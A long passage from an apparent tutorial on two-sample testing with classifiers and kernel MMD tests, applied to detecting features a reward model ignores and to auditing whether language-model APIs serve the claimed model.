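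To test whether a model predicts labels with the right probabilities, Chen and Lei paired each input's true label with a label drawn from the model's predictions, and kept each pair together when splitting the data. In a test with matched prompts, the approved answer and the model answer to each prompt form the same kind of pair.

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) splits the variance of the classifier's measured accuracy into a part due to the finite test set, which is at most 1/(4n), and a part due to differences between training runs. It reports the mean and standard deviation over repeated runs. Reporting only the best run would not be valid, because with ten independent tries at a significance level of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

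### Statistics that use more than accuracy

Accuracy uses only whether each predicted probability is above or below one half. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* that a highly confident output therefore counts the same as a very uncertain one, which makes the statistic much noisier. Three alternatives use the classifier's scores directly.

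| Statistic | Value if the groups are the same | Value in the example, with an ideal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Mean logit of approved answers minus mean logit of model answers | 0 | 0.42 |
| AUC: chance that an approved answer scores above a model answer | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Mean probability for approved answers minus mean for model answers | 0 | 0.10 |

In the example, the alternatives have no advantage because the ideal classifier gives only two scores, one for answers with a warning and one for answers without. All four statistics therefore measure the same 30-point gap in warnings. They differ when some answers give much stronger evidence than others of which sample they came from.

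In *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, Cheng and Cloninger (2019) proposed the difference in mean logits as a test statistic. With an ideal classifier, it estimates the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the distributions. They tried it on a rare difference, comparing numbers from a standard normal distribution with numbers from the same distribution except that 8% came from a narrow cluster around 3. With 200 training and 200 test items, the logit statistic had a power of about 80%, compared with about 20% for both accuracy and a kernel test with default settings. The kernel test's power rose to 57% when it used all 400 items and the best kernel width.

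Cheng and Cloninger attribute the gap to the variance added by reducing each logit to its sign. But they calculate that an ideal classifier would have almost the same signal-to-noise ratio with logits (0.27) as with accuracy (0.26), so much of the gap probably comes from imperfect training. Accuracy depends on exactly where the classifier's boundary lies, and a network trained on 200 items can easily misplace it.

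Rank statistics, of which the AUC is the best known, avoid this problem because they use only the order of the scores. *Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2025) compared rank-based tests with the accuracy test on two normal distributions, moving the classifier's boundary away from its best position. The accuracy test soon lost its power, but the rank-based tests kept theirs because moving the boundary doesn't change the order of the scores. Rank-based tests also did better with trained classifiers on an astronomy problem, where a generative model reconstructed images of galaxies with a known bias. At a moderate bias, the accuracy test detected the bias in 76% of 50 repetitions and a rank test on the same data detected it in 92%. When Bansal and colleagues used the full bias but moved the classifier's weights 80% of the way towards random values, the figures were 40% and 74%.

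One test keeps its false-alarm rate exact at any sample size and with any classifier. It uses the classifier to rank each item from one group among a fresh set of items from the other. If the two groups have the same distribution, the ranks are uniformly distributed, which a standard test can check. The method needs many items from the second group, but someone testing a reward model can use model samples as that group, since more are easy to draw.

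The AUC also lets the tester check whether the groups differ by more than a chosen amount, which is useful when harmless differences are almost certain to exist. Chen and Lei test whether the ideal classifier's AUC exceeds 0.5 by more than a tolerance δ. The largest δ that the test rejects gives a lower confidence bound on the separation between the groups. In the example, with 100 test answers of each kind and a measured AUC of 0.65, the tester could be 95% confident that the ideal AUC is at least about 0.60. A poor classifier lowers this bound but doesn't invalidate it, because no classifier has a higher AUC than the ideal one.

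The last row of the table is an example of a witness function, which is any function that gives each item a number. The statistic is the difference between the function's means in the two groups, and accuracy is the special case in which the function only takes the values 0 and 1. Kübler and colleagues proved that the witness function with the most power in large samples is the one that minimises the squared error in predicting the labels. For groups of equal size, this function is the probability that an item belongs to the first group, which ordinary classifier training is already designed to estimate.

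In tests of 33 kinds of change on each of two image collections, rounding the same classifier's probabilities to 0 or 1 reduced average power at every sample size, for example from 0.61 to 0.51 with 500 images. This is good evidence for using the unrounded probabilities. They are also less fragile than logits, because one wildly overconfident prediction can dominate a mean of logits but not a mean of probabilities. The argument for logits, or log odds, is that averaging them over one group approximates the likelihood ratio, which is the most powerful statistic when both distributions are known. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) uses this average. Its tests beat the corresponding accuracy tests in simulations, although MMD was among the best methods when two normal distributions differed only in their means.

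### Conference articles and facial expressions

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the accuracy test on real data, using a very small neural network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. The tasks were to distinguish subject categories among 5,903 articles from the machine-learning conference NIPS, and to distinguish photographs of positive facial expressions (happy, neutral or surprised) from negative ones (afraid, angry or disgusted). They used a significance level of 0.01 and averaged the article results over 500 trials. They compared the classifier with several kernel tests, including MMD and the mean embedding test, which compares average similarities at a few chosen points.

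| Groups compared | Test size | Classifier | MMD | Mean embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | |
| Bayesian inference with itself | 215 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| Mixed expressions with each other | 201 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| *Power* | | | | |
| Bayesian inference and deep learning | 216 | 1.00 | 0.906 | 0.954 |
| Bayesian inference and learning theory | 138 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.990 |
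| Bayesian inference and neuroscience | 394 | 1.00 | 0.952 | 1.00 |
| Learning theory and deep learning | 149 | 1.00 | 0.876 | 0.956 |
| Learning theory and neuroscience | 146 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.960 |
| Positive and negative expressions | 201 | 0.997 | 1.00 | 0.998 |

The classifier detected the difference between article categories in every trial. MMD matched it on two of the five pairs, and the mean embedding test matched it on one. On the faces, MMD was very slightly better than the classifier. The classifier also raised fewer false alarms than the significance level allows, while MMD raised about twice as many, so MMD's lower power on some pairs can't be explained by it being too conservative.

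These were easy problems, however. Articles on neuroscience and on learning theory use different vocabularies, and results this close to 1 can't show which test would be better at finding a subtle difference. A missing warning in an otherwise similar answer would be much harder to detect.

### When accuracy is nearly as good as the best test

Learning to classify seems harder than deciding whether two groups differ, so one might expect the detour through a classifier to waste a lot of data. Ramdas and colleagues examined this for two normal distributions in d dimensions that have the same known covariance and may differ in their means. Let Ψ be the distance between the means, measured in units of the spread, and let n be the number of items in each group. When the difference is small compared with the noise (Ψ² much less than d/n), the best possible test has a power of about

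Φ(nΨ²/√(8d) − z),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a significance level of 0.05. They found that the accuracy of Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier, gives a test whose power depends on n, d and Ψ in the same way, apart from a constant factor. Such a test is called rate-optimal. For a fixed Ψ, n needs to grow only a little faster than √d, so the test can succeed while the classifier is still barely better than chance.

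Kim and colleagues later showed that the constant is 1/√π, or about 0.56. It multiplies the first term in the formula, so the accuracy test needs about 1.8 times as much data as the best test. When the best test has a power of 80%, the accuracy test has only about 40%. They found the same factor when the covariance is unknown and both methods ignore correlations between features. For classifiers in general, they proved a weaker result, that the power approaches 1 as the samples grow if the true accuracy stays above 50% by a fixed amount.

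They therefore recommend a test designed for the likely difference when data are scarce and the tester can specify that difference. For example, someone who already suspects that warnings are missing would do better to compare 80% with 50% directly, using all 400 answers, without training a classifier. They recommend a flexible classifier when the data are plentiful and complex and nobody knows what the difference might be. A search for ignored features usually starts in the second situation.

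### Choosing a classifier for text

The simplest option is a logistic regression on a table of named features, such as length, number of sources cited and whether the answer includes a warning. It needs few answers and its weights are easy to read, but it can't find a feature that nobody thought to list. A linear model on text embeddings needs no list, and it can work with a few hundred answers because most of the learning happened during the embedding model's training. But an embedding may keep an answer's topic and tone while losing a small detail, such as one wrong dose in a long medical answer. A fine-tuned language model reads the full text and can learn to detect such details, though it generally needs more examples and can more easily memorise the ones it has.

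Kübler and colleagues measured a similar trade-off with images by running their test on raw pixels and on the ten output probabilities of a pretrained image classifier. When some images of one class were removed, the test had a power of 0.77 on the classifier outputs with 100 images, compared with 0.50 on pixels. When faint noise was added, the test reached 0.80 on pixels with 10,000 images but only 0.03 on the classifier outputs. The classifier had learned to ignore noise, and more images could not recover the information it discarded. A text embedding model that ignores the feature in question would cause the same failure.

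Trying more than one kind of classifier is therefore sensible. The tester can compare them by cross-validation within the training set, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab allow, and apply only the best one to the test set. A tester who applies all of them to the test set has to correct for multiple testing, for instance by dividing the significance level by the number of classifiers.

### Leakage

The p-value is valid only if the test items are independent of the training items and of each other. Text data often violate this condition, sometimes badly enough to produce near-perfect accuracy when there is no difference.

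Suppose both groups come from the same distribution, but each answer appears as a family of four slightly edited versions with the same label. After a random even split, each version in the test set has a probability of about 7/8 of having at least one other member of its family in the training set. A classifier that memorises the training set labels these versions correctly and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is about 94%. Permuting the labels of individual versions doesn't correct for this, because versions of the same answer can then get different labels. The tester should remove near-duplicates, or else keep each family on one side of the split and permute the labels of whole families.

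Unless the tester splits the data by prompt, a classifier that memorizes each prompt's subject can make the accuracy too high or too low. The accuracy is too high if all the answers to a prompt come from one group. It can be too low with matched pairs, because when the approved answer to a prompt is in the training set and the model answer is in the test set, the classifier will label the model answer "approved". This can push the accuracy below 50% and hide a real difference.

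Even after a correct split, answers to the same prompt are not independent. Take a test set of 200 answers, ten to each of 20 prompts. In the worst case, the classifier is either right about all ten answers to a prompt or wrong about all ten, so the test has only 20 independent results. An accuracy of 60% would then be 0.9 standard deviations above chance, rather than the 2.8 calculated by treating all 200 answers as independent. A permutation test can allow for this by choosing prompts at random and swapping the labels "approved" and "model" on all the answers to each chosen prompt.

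The tester can catch such mistakes by running the whole procedure on two groups that should not differ, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab did with the Bayesian articles. For example, the tester can divide the approved answers at random into two groups, keeping the answers to each prompt and any near-duplicates together, and test one group against the other. Over many random divisions, a test at a significance level of 0.05 should reject at most about 5% of the time. If it rejects much more often, information is leaking somewhere in the procedure.

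## Testing with a kernel

A kernel test can use all of the data for the comparison, whereas a classifier test sets aside part of it for training. The kernel test needs no training because the tester chooses in advance a kernel, which is a function that measures the similarity between two items. If approved answers and model answers come from the same distribution, the average similarity is the same for two approved answers, two model answers, or one of each. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far the data depart from this equality.

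### Comparing average similarities

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that returns a number for how similar two items are. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the squared MMD as

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are independent positive examples, y and y′ are independent model samples, and E is the average. A measure of similarity can serve as the kernel only if it is the inner product of two lists of features, one for each item. The lists may be infinitely long. Squared MMD is then the squared distance between the two groups' average lists, so it can't be negative.

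In the chatbot example with independent features, the kernel k is 1 if two answers agree on both clarity and warnings, and 0 otherwise. Two approved answers agree on both with probability 0.4624. The probability is 0.34 for two model answers, and also for one approved answer and one model answer. Squared MMD is therefore 0.4624 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.1224.

For this kernel, squared MMD is also the sum of the squared differences between the two groups' frequencies:

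| Kind of answer | Positive examples | Model samples | Difference | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, with a warning | 0.64 | 0.40 | +0.24 | 0.0576 |
| Clear, no warning | 0.16 | 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.0576 |
| Unclear, with a warning | 0.16 | 0.10 | +0.06 | 0.0036 |
| Unclear, no warning | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.0036 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1224 |

The name comes from an equivalent definition of MMD as the largest difference between a function's means on the two groups, across a family of functions determined by the kernel. The function with the largest difference is called the witness function. Its value for an item is proportional to the item's average similarity to the positive examples minus its average similarity to the model samples. In the example, these values are proportional to the differences in the table, and the MMD is √0.1224, or 0.35.

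### The estimate and its p-value

With m positive examples and n model samples, the unbiased estimate replaces each average with an average over pairs:

1/(m(m − 1)) · Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) · Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out the pairs in which i = j. Every answer is identical to itself, so including those pairs would raise the estimate by about 0.006 on average with 200 answers in each group. Without them, the estimate is right on average and can be slightly negative when the groups are alike.

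A permutation test then gives the p-value. The tester calculates each pair's similarity only once, because shuffling the labels doesn't change it. In the example with 200 answers in each group, the shuffled estimates average 0, and only about one in 20 exceeds 0.012. An estimate near 0.12 would be very strong evidence that the groups differ. If the prompts are matched, the tester has to shuffle labels within each prompt, as with a classifier test.

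### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The kernel in the example is characteristic for the four kinds of answer, and so is the widely used Gaussian kernel for lists of numbers such as embeddings:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the items and σ is the bandwidth.

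A kernel that counts how many features two answers share is not characteristic. In both base distributions used earlier, the one with warnings independent of clarity and the one in which they conflict, half the answers are clear and half carry a warning. The MMD with the counting kernel depends only on these proportions, so it is exactly zero. The kernel that requires both features to match gives a squared MMD of 0.09, because the combinations of features have different frequencies in the two distributions.

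The guarantee applies to the distributions, but a finite sample may contain no sign of the difference between them. Gretton and colleagues prove that this limits every two-sample test, using an example much like the generator that can only copy its 10,000 stored screwdrivers. If those were a random sample of real screwdrivers, 100 draws from the generator would contain no repeats about 61% of the time. No test could distinguish 100 draws without repeats from 100 new real screwdrivers.

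### Why the choice of kernel matters

With a kernel that compares only clarity, the MMD in the chatbot example is zero, so even a million answers would not reveal the missing warnings. This is the problem of representation again. The kernel also determines how much weight each difference it detects gets. In the table, the unclear answers contribute only 6% of squared MMD because they are rare. Pearson's chi-squared test divides each squared difference by the expected frequency, so they would contribute about 20% of its statistic. Gretton and colleagues note that squared MMD may not be the best statistic when there are only a few kinds of item.

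A kernel that is too strict can also hide a difference. Suppose the tester records ten more yes-or-no features, each present at random in half the answers of both groups. A kernel that requires all 12 features to match finds very few matches, and squared MMD falls to 0.00012. With 200 answers in each group, that is less than half the standard deviation of the shuffled estimates. The counting kernel gives 0.18, which is more than seven standard deviations. The characteristic kernel would find the difference only with far more data.

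*Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies squared MMD by the same constant, so the right way to compare kernels is by the power of their tests. The values 0.18 and 0.00012 alone don't show which kernel is better.

The test needs to compare answers rather than scores, because scores alone don't identify the feature that a model ignores. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses MMD to compare the scores of two reward models, after scaling each set to have mean 0 and variance 1. This can show that the models distribute their scores differently, but two models can have identical distributions of scores and still rank the answers in opposite orders.

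### Bandwidth and combinations of kernels

With a Gaussian kernel, the tester has to choose the bandwidth. The MMD approaches zero if the bandwidth is close to zero, because every item is then similar only to itself, and also if it is very large, because all items are then equally similar. Gretton and colleagues set the bandwidth to the median distance between items in the combined sample, which they call a heuristic. For chatbot answers, that distance may mostly reflect differences in topic, and a missing warning may change an embedding by much less.

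Combining several kernels is one way to avoid relying on a single bandwidth. Adding two kernels adds their squared MMDs, but using more kernels is not always better. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DUAL*, combined 20 kernels on an artificial problem and found that some random subsets of five had more power than all 20 together. They also found that a strong kernel gained more from being combined with a somewhat weaker kernel that detected different things than with a stronger one that detected the same things. Adding a very weak kernel helped least, however different it was.

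The method accounts for how strongly the kernels' estimates vary together, and uses a training set to select kernels that are powerful and different from each other. For chatbot answers, a kernel on embeddings and another on a table of named features would probably complement each other better than two Gaussian kernels with similar bandwidths.

### Deep kernels

A Gaussian kernel treats every region and direction of the data in the same way. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two groups that each form nine clusters in the same nine places. The clusters are round in one group and stretched in various directions in the other. No single bandwidth suits all of them, so they train a neural network φ to represent the items and use the kernel

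k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) · κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] · q(x, y).

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel on the network's output and q is a Gaussian kernel on the original items. Because ε is positive, the whole kernel stays characteristic even if the network discards information.

Training maximises J = MMD²/σ₁, where σ₁/√n is approximately the standard deviation of the estimate when the distributions differ. In large samples, the power is approximately

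Φ(√n · J − r/(√n · σ₁)),

where r is the rejection threshold for n times the estimate. The first term dominates as n grows, so the kernel with the largest J has the most power. In the chatbot example with two features, the matching kernel has a J of 0.22 and the counting kernel 0.23, although their squared MMDs are 0.12 and 0.18. Training to maximise squared MMD alone could simply multiply the kernel by a large number, which would not improve the test.

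The tester trains the kernel on one part of the data and runs the permutation test on the rest. Liu and colleagues compared this test with classifier tests and with a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth they chose by the same criterion. The table gives the power at a significance level of 0.05.

| Groups compared | Items per group | Classifier accuracy | Classifier logits | Gaussian kernel | Deep kernel |
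|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generated handwritten digits | 200 | 0.193 | 0.234 | 0.188 | 0.555 |
| Real and generated handwritten digits | 400 | 0.646 | 0.706 | 0.363 | 0.996 |
| Particle collisions with and without a Higgs boson | 3,000 | 0.257 | 0.399 | 0.376 | 0.403 |
| Original and newly collected test photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,031 | 0.452 | 0.529 | 0.316 | 0.744 |

The digit test is the most like checking a concept model, because it compares real items with a model's output. The deep kernel had a large advantage on the digits and almost none on the physics data. None of these problems involved text.

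### Classifier tests as kernel tests

Once the classifier is trained, a classifier test is an MMD test with an unusual kernel. Let k(x, y) be 1/4 if the classifier labels both items "approved", and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues prove that the MMD equals the distance between the classifier's accuracy and 1/2. In the chatbot example, the best classifier is 65% accurate, so the MMD is 0.15. If the kernel is instead the product of the two items' logits, the MMD is the difference between the groups' mean logits.

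The accuracy test is only "almost" a special case of the deep kernel test because the training differs. A classifier is trained to predict labels, whereas a deep kernel is trained to maximise J. Training also fixes a classifier's whole scoring rule but only a deep kernel's representation, and the test data then determine the kernel's witness function.

To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues trained the same networks both as classifiers and to maximise J, then averaged each test's power over four problems. The deep kernel had more power than the difference in mean logits only when the networks were trained to maximise J (0.761 against 0.704). When they were trained as classifiers, the deep kernel had a power of 0.597 and the difference in mean logits 0.658.

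### Learning without giving up test data

Training a kernel or classifier leaves less data for the test. Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024) make up for some of this loss in *A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing*. They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses items and reconstructs them, on all the data without group labels. They then train a classifier or deep kernel on the compressed training items and run the test on the remaining ones.

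The first stage can't cause extra false alarms, because shuffling the labels would not change what the autoencoder learned. It can increase power because kernel tests detect fewer kinds of difference when items have many dimensions relative to the sample size. The method had more power than leading alternatives on artificial data and images. A pretrained text embedding offers a similar benefit, since its training didn't use the group labels either.

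*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) describes a test that requires no training. It pairs each item from one group with each item from the other, takes a weighted average of each pair, and adds random noise. If the groups have the same distribution, averages weighted three to one toward the first group have the same distribution as averages weighted three to one toward the second. The test compares two such sets of averages and sets its threshold by shuffling the group labels. In the paper's experiments, it matched or outperformed the best kernel tests. Text answers have to be turned into lists of numbers before they can be averaged, so the result would still depend on the embedding.

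### Other measures of difference

MMD is well suited to detecting smooth, widespread differences but can miss small local ones. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) instead uses kernels to estimate the ratio of the two densities. The logarithm of this ratio gives the reward error. The test calculates one of several divergences, such as KL divergence, from the ratio and uses permutations to get a p-value.

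One of these, the hockey-stick divergence, adds up the amounts by which items' frequencies in one group exceed γ times their frequencies in the other. In the chatbot example, 50% of model answers and 20% of positive examples lack a warning. The divergence of the model samples from the positive examples is therefore 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1 with γ = 2, and zero with γ = 3. A tester could use γ to ignore mild differences in style, but the null hypothesis of a permutation test would still be that the two distributions are identical.

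No divergence was best in all of their experiments, but in most cases at least one worked well. They therefore also offer a test that combines several divergences, which is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know whether the fault affects many answers slightly or a few severely.

### A worked case: which model is an API serving?

Companies that sell access to language models through APIs return text without showing how they run the model. A company may quantize the model (store its weights at lower precision) to save money, or may add a watermark, a statistical pattern that makes the text traceable. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses MMD to check whether an API's answers have the same distribution as those of the published model.

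Their kernel is zero for answers to different prompts. For answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which the two texts have the same token. This is the counting kernel with token positions in place of features. It isn't characteristic, because it compares only how often each token appears at each position.

In simulations, they used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and drew an average of ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt from each source. At a significance level of 0.05, the median power was 77.4%. The kernel made an enormous difference, as these results for the model Llama-3 8B show:

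| Kernel | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens by position | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Edit distance | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Identical answers only | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The last kernel is characteristic, but two 50-token answers are hardly ever identical, so there are almost no matches to count. The edit-distance kernel is e^−d, where d is the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other. It probably fails for a similar reason, since ten edits reduce the similarity to about 0.00005.

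Power also depended on the model and the prompts. With 8-bit weights, power was 1.00 for Spanish passages and 0.11 for English ones. The test had low power to detect the small change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one model from one provider) in the summer of 2024, covering nine providers and four of Meta's Llama models. They compared text by characters, because APIs often don't return tokens, and flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from that of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the model. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Each audit cost less than $1.

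The estimated squared MMD also served as an effect size. For one provider's Llama-3 8B, it was 0.03, about the same as between the genuine model and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On a programming benchmark, larger values tended to go with larger differences in accuracy (R² = 0.39). Some of the endpoints that differed were more accurate than the reference, so the test can show that answers have changed but not whether they are worse.

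For reward models, the kernel test needs at least two approved answers and two model answers to the same prompt, so that each group contains a pair to compare. When answers from one source are expensive, as approved answers usually are, drawing more from the other slightly increases the test's power.

### What later audits found

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much lower power for the same test. Against quantized versions of smaller models, power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05. When a provider sent only 20% of requests to a substitute model, the test did no better than chance. The definition of squared MMD explains much of this second result. If a fifth of the answers come from another distribution, every difference in frequency is a fifth as large, and squared MMD is a twenty-fifth as large. An ignored feature that matters for only a fifth of answers would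 be just as hard to find.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) replaces MMD with ranks based on the probability that the reference model assigns to each answer, and reports greater power. But the tester needs those probabilities, which aren't available for human-approved answers.

Harmless differences are a more fundamental difficulty. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own sampling temperatures and system prompts (hidden instructions placed before the user's request), so a comparison with a single reference setup can wrongly flag these choices as a change of model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this by adding system prompts to unchanged models. The test of Gao and colleagues wrongly reported a substitution in 67% of cases, and the rank-based test in 53%.

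Their own test had a false-positive rate of 7%. It offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and records which one the model uses. The kernel is 1 if two responses come from the same template and choose the same option, and 0 otherwise. This exact-match kernel failed on free text but works well here because each template typically has only four to six options. With 20 templates and 50 responses to each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models.

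Squared MMD is then a sum over templates, so the tester can see which ones contributed most. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also uses categorical responses, but it tests each prompt separately with a table of counts and then combines the p-values. That suits cases where only a few prompts reveal a difference.

These results suggest that, for a reward model, it is better to record the features that might matter, such as warnings or cited sources, than to compare raw text, which also reflects the habits of whoever wrote the approved answers.

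### Choosing between a kernel and a classifier

| | Fixed kernel | Deep kernel | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data available for the test | All of it | The held-out part | The held-out part |
| Best suited to | Small samples with a good representation | Complex differences and at least a few hundred items | Complex differences, especially in text a pretrained model can read |
| Computing cost | No training; grows with the square of the sample size | Training, then grows with the square of the test sample | Mostly training; the test itself is cheap |
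| Main result | Squared MMD | Squared MMD | Accuracy or AUC |

Sample size is usually the first consideration. Fifty approved answers are too few to train most models, so a fixed kernel on a short table of features or a good embedding is the natural choice. With several hundred or more, training becomes worthwhile. In Liu and colleagues' digit experiment, the accuracy test was no better than the Gaussian kernel at 200 images per group but far better at 400. These numbers depend on the problem, so they are only a rough guide.

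Kernels also work for data that aren't lists of numbers, as long as there is a suitable measure of similarity between two items. Gretton and colleagues, for example, used kernels to compare collections of graphs. For long chatbot answers, such a measure is hard to write down, so a fine-tuned language model is often the better choice.

Computing time seldom determines which test to use at the sample sizes in most reward-model checks. Two groups of 200 answers have about 80,000 pairs, which a computer handles in well under a second once it has the embeddings. Two groups of 100,000 have about 20 billion. Gretton and colleagues give an estimate that uses only a small share of the pairs but is noisier. *Low-Rank Thinning* (2025) compresses each sample before comparing them, and *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) changes the statistic so that its null distribution is approximately normal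 and the tester doesn't need to shuffle labels. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, deep kernels and classifiers took about the same time overall.

Classifier results are easier to explain than kernel results. Most people can understand that a classifier identified the source of 65% of new answers when guessing would get 50%. A squared MMD of 0.1224 is hard to interpret without knowing the kernel and having a value to compare it with, such as the squared MMD between two groups of approved answers written by different people. But when the kernel uses only a few named features, a table of differences in those features explains the result better than a classifier's accuracy does. Some kernel methods also return readable features or typical examples.

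## How many samples are needed, and what a negative result means

When a test finds no difference between approved answers and model answers, the reward model may be sound, or the test may have had little chance of detecting its fault. The tester can judge that chance from the test's power, preferably before paying anyone to write or approve answers.

### The power of an accuracy test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the classifier test based on accuracy:

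power ≈ Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²))

- ε is the classifier's margin, meaning its true accuracy on new items minus 1/2.
- n is the number of test items in both groups together.
- z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to the significance level (1.645 for a level of 0.05).
- Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, as before.

The test rejects when the measured accuracy is above 1/2 + z/(2√n). The measured accuracy has mean 1/2 + ε and variance (1/4 − ε²)/n, and the formula gives the probability that it lands above the threshold.

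In the chatbot example with independent features, the best classifier is right 65% of the time, so ε is 0.15. With 50 test items, the numerator is 0.15 × 7.07 − 0.82 = 0.24 and the denominator is 0.48, so the power is Φ(0.50), or 0.69. The table gives the results for this and weaker classifiers at a significance level of 0.05.

| True accuracy | Power with 50 test items | With 100 | With 200 | Test items for 80% power |
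|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.69 | 0.92 | over 0.99 | 67 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 153 |
| 55% | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.41 | about 620 |
| 51% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | about 15,500 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of test items needed. These numbers don't include the training items, and they depend on the accuracy of the classifier the tester actually trains, which a small pilot run can roughly estimate.

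The formula slightly overstates power for small samples because accuracy can change only in steps of one item. With 50 items, the exact binomial test needs 32 right guesses, since 31 or more would occur by chance with probability 0.06. The power is then about 0.62, rather than the 0.69 the formula gives. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2016) gives these steps as one reason why accuracy tests did worse than direct comparisons of group averages in its simulations, which used 40 items with 23 features each. The paper estimates that an accuracy test needs at least 6.3 times as much data, but it uses an early version of the theory from which Kim and colleagues later derived the factor of 1.8.

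### Rare defects

Suppose that 1% of approved answers and 3% of model answers contain a dangerous instruction, and that the groups are otherwise identical. The best classifier guesses "model" when the instruction is present and "approved" otherwise. It is right for 99% of approved answers and 3% of model answers, so its accuracy is 51%. Even with this classifier, the accuracy test needs about 15,500 test items to detect the difference between the groups with 80% power, as the table shows.

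A tester who already suspects the defect can count it in each group and test whether the model's rate is higher. The number of answers needed in each group is

(1.645 · √(2 · 0.02 · 0.98) + 0.84 · √(0.01 · 0.99 + 0.03 · 0.97))² / 0.02²,

or about 600. In this formula, 0.84 is the normal value for 80% power, the 0.02 under the first root is the average rate, and the 0.02 in the denominator is the difference between the rates. A typical result would be 6 defects among the approved answers and 18 among the model answers.

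The accuracy test needs about 13 times as many answers because it allows for chance variation in every guess. A guess that is right half the time has a variance of 0.25, whereas an indicator for a defect found in 2% of answers has a variance of about 0.02. Permuting the labels removes most of this disadvantage if the classifier flags only the defective answers. But the classifier has to learn to recognize the defect, and 1,200 answers contain only about 24 examples of it.

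Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, show that a classifier can miss a rare difference at the usual cutoff but detect it at a higher one. One of their groups came from a 12-dimensional normal distribution, and the other came from the same distribution except that 1% of its items came from a shifted cluster. They trained a random forest, a standard classifier, and applied it to 10,000 new items from each group. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, it was right about 49.9% of the time, and the permutation p-value was 0.65. With a cutoff of 0.7, it assigned only 88 items to the second group, 75 of them correctly, and the p-value fell to 0.0009. Accuracy at that cutoff was 50.3%, for which the binomial calculation would give a p-value of 0.19. A tester can also use a high cutoff, but has to choose it on the training data or correct for having tried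 several.

It therefore makes sense to test a list of named features alongside the overall test. Testing 20 features means dividing the significance level by 20, which raises the requirement for the rare defect from about 600 answers per group to about 1,300. That is still a sixth of what the accuracy test needs. The overall test remains useful for detecting larger differences in features that are not on the list.

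### Many dimensions and few differences

The same dilution happens when each answer is a long list of numbers and the groups differ in only a few of them. Suppose that the numbers are independent, and that just one of them differs between the groups, by 0.4 standard deviations on average. With 100 answers in each group, a test that adds up the squared differences between the group averages has this power at a significance level of 0.05:

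| Numbers per answer | Power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 |

Each extra number adds random variation to the total but no signal.

Kernel tests have the same weakness. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, worked out MMD for two normal distributions in d dimensions whose means differ by δ standard deviations in one dimension. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth close to the median distance,

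MMD² ≈ δ²/(e(d + 2)),

where e is 2.718. For δ = 1, squared MMD falls from about 0.03 in ten dimensions to about 0.004 in a hundred. The random variation in its estimate shrinks as well, but only in proportion to 1/√d, so the tester needs about ten times as many answers with 10,000 dimensions as with 100. This bandwidth is the best choice here. With a much smaller one, squared MMD shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added.

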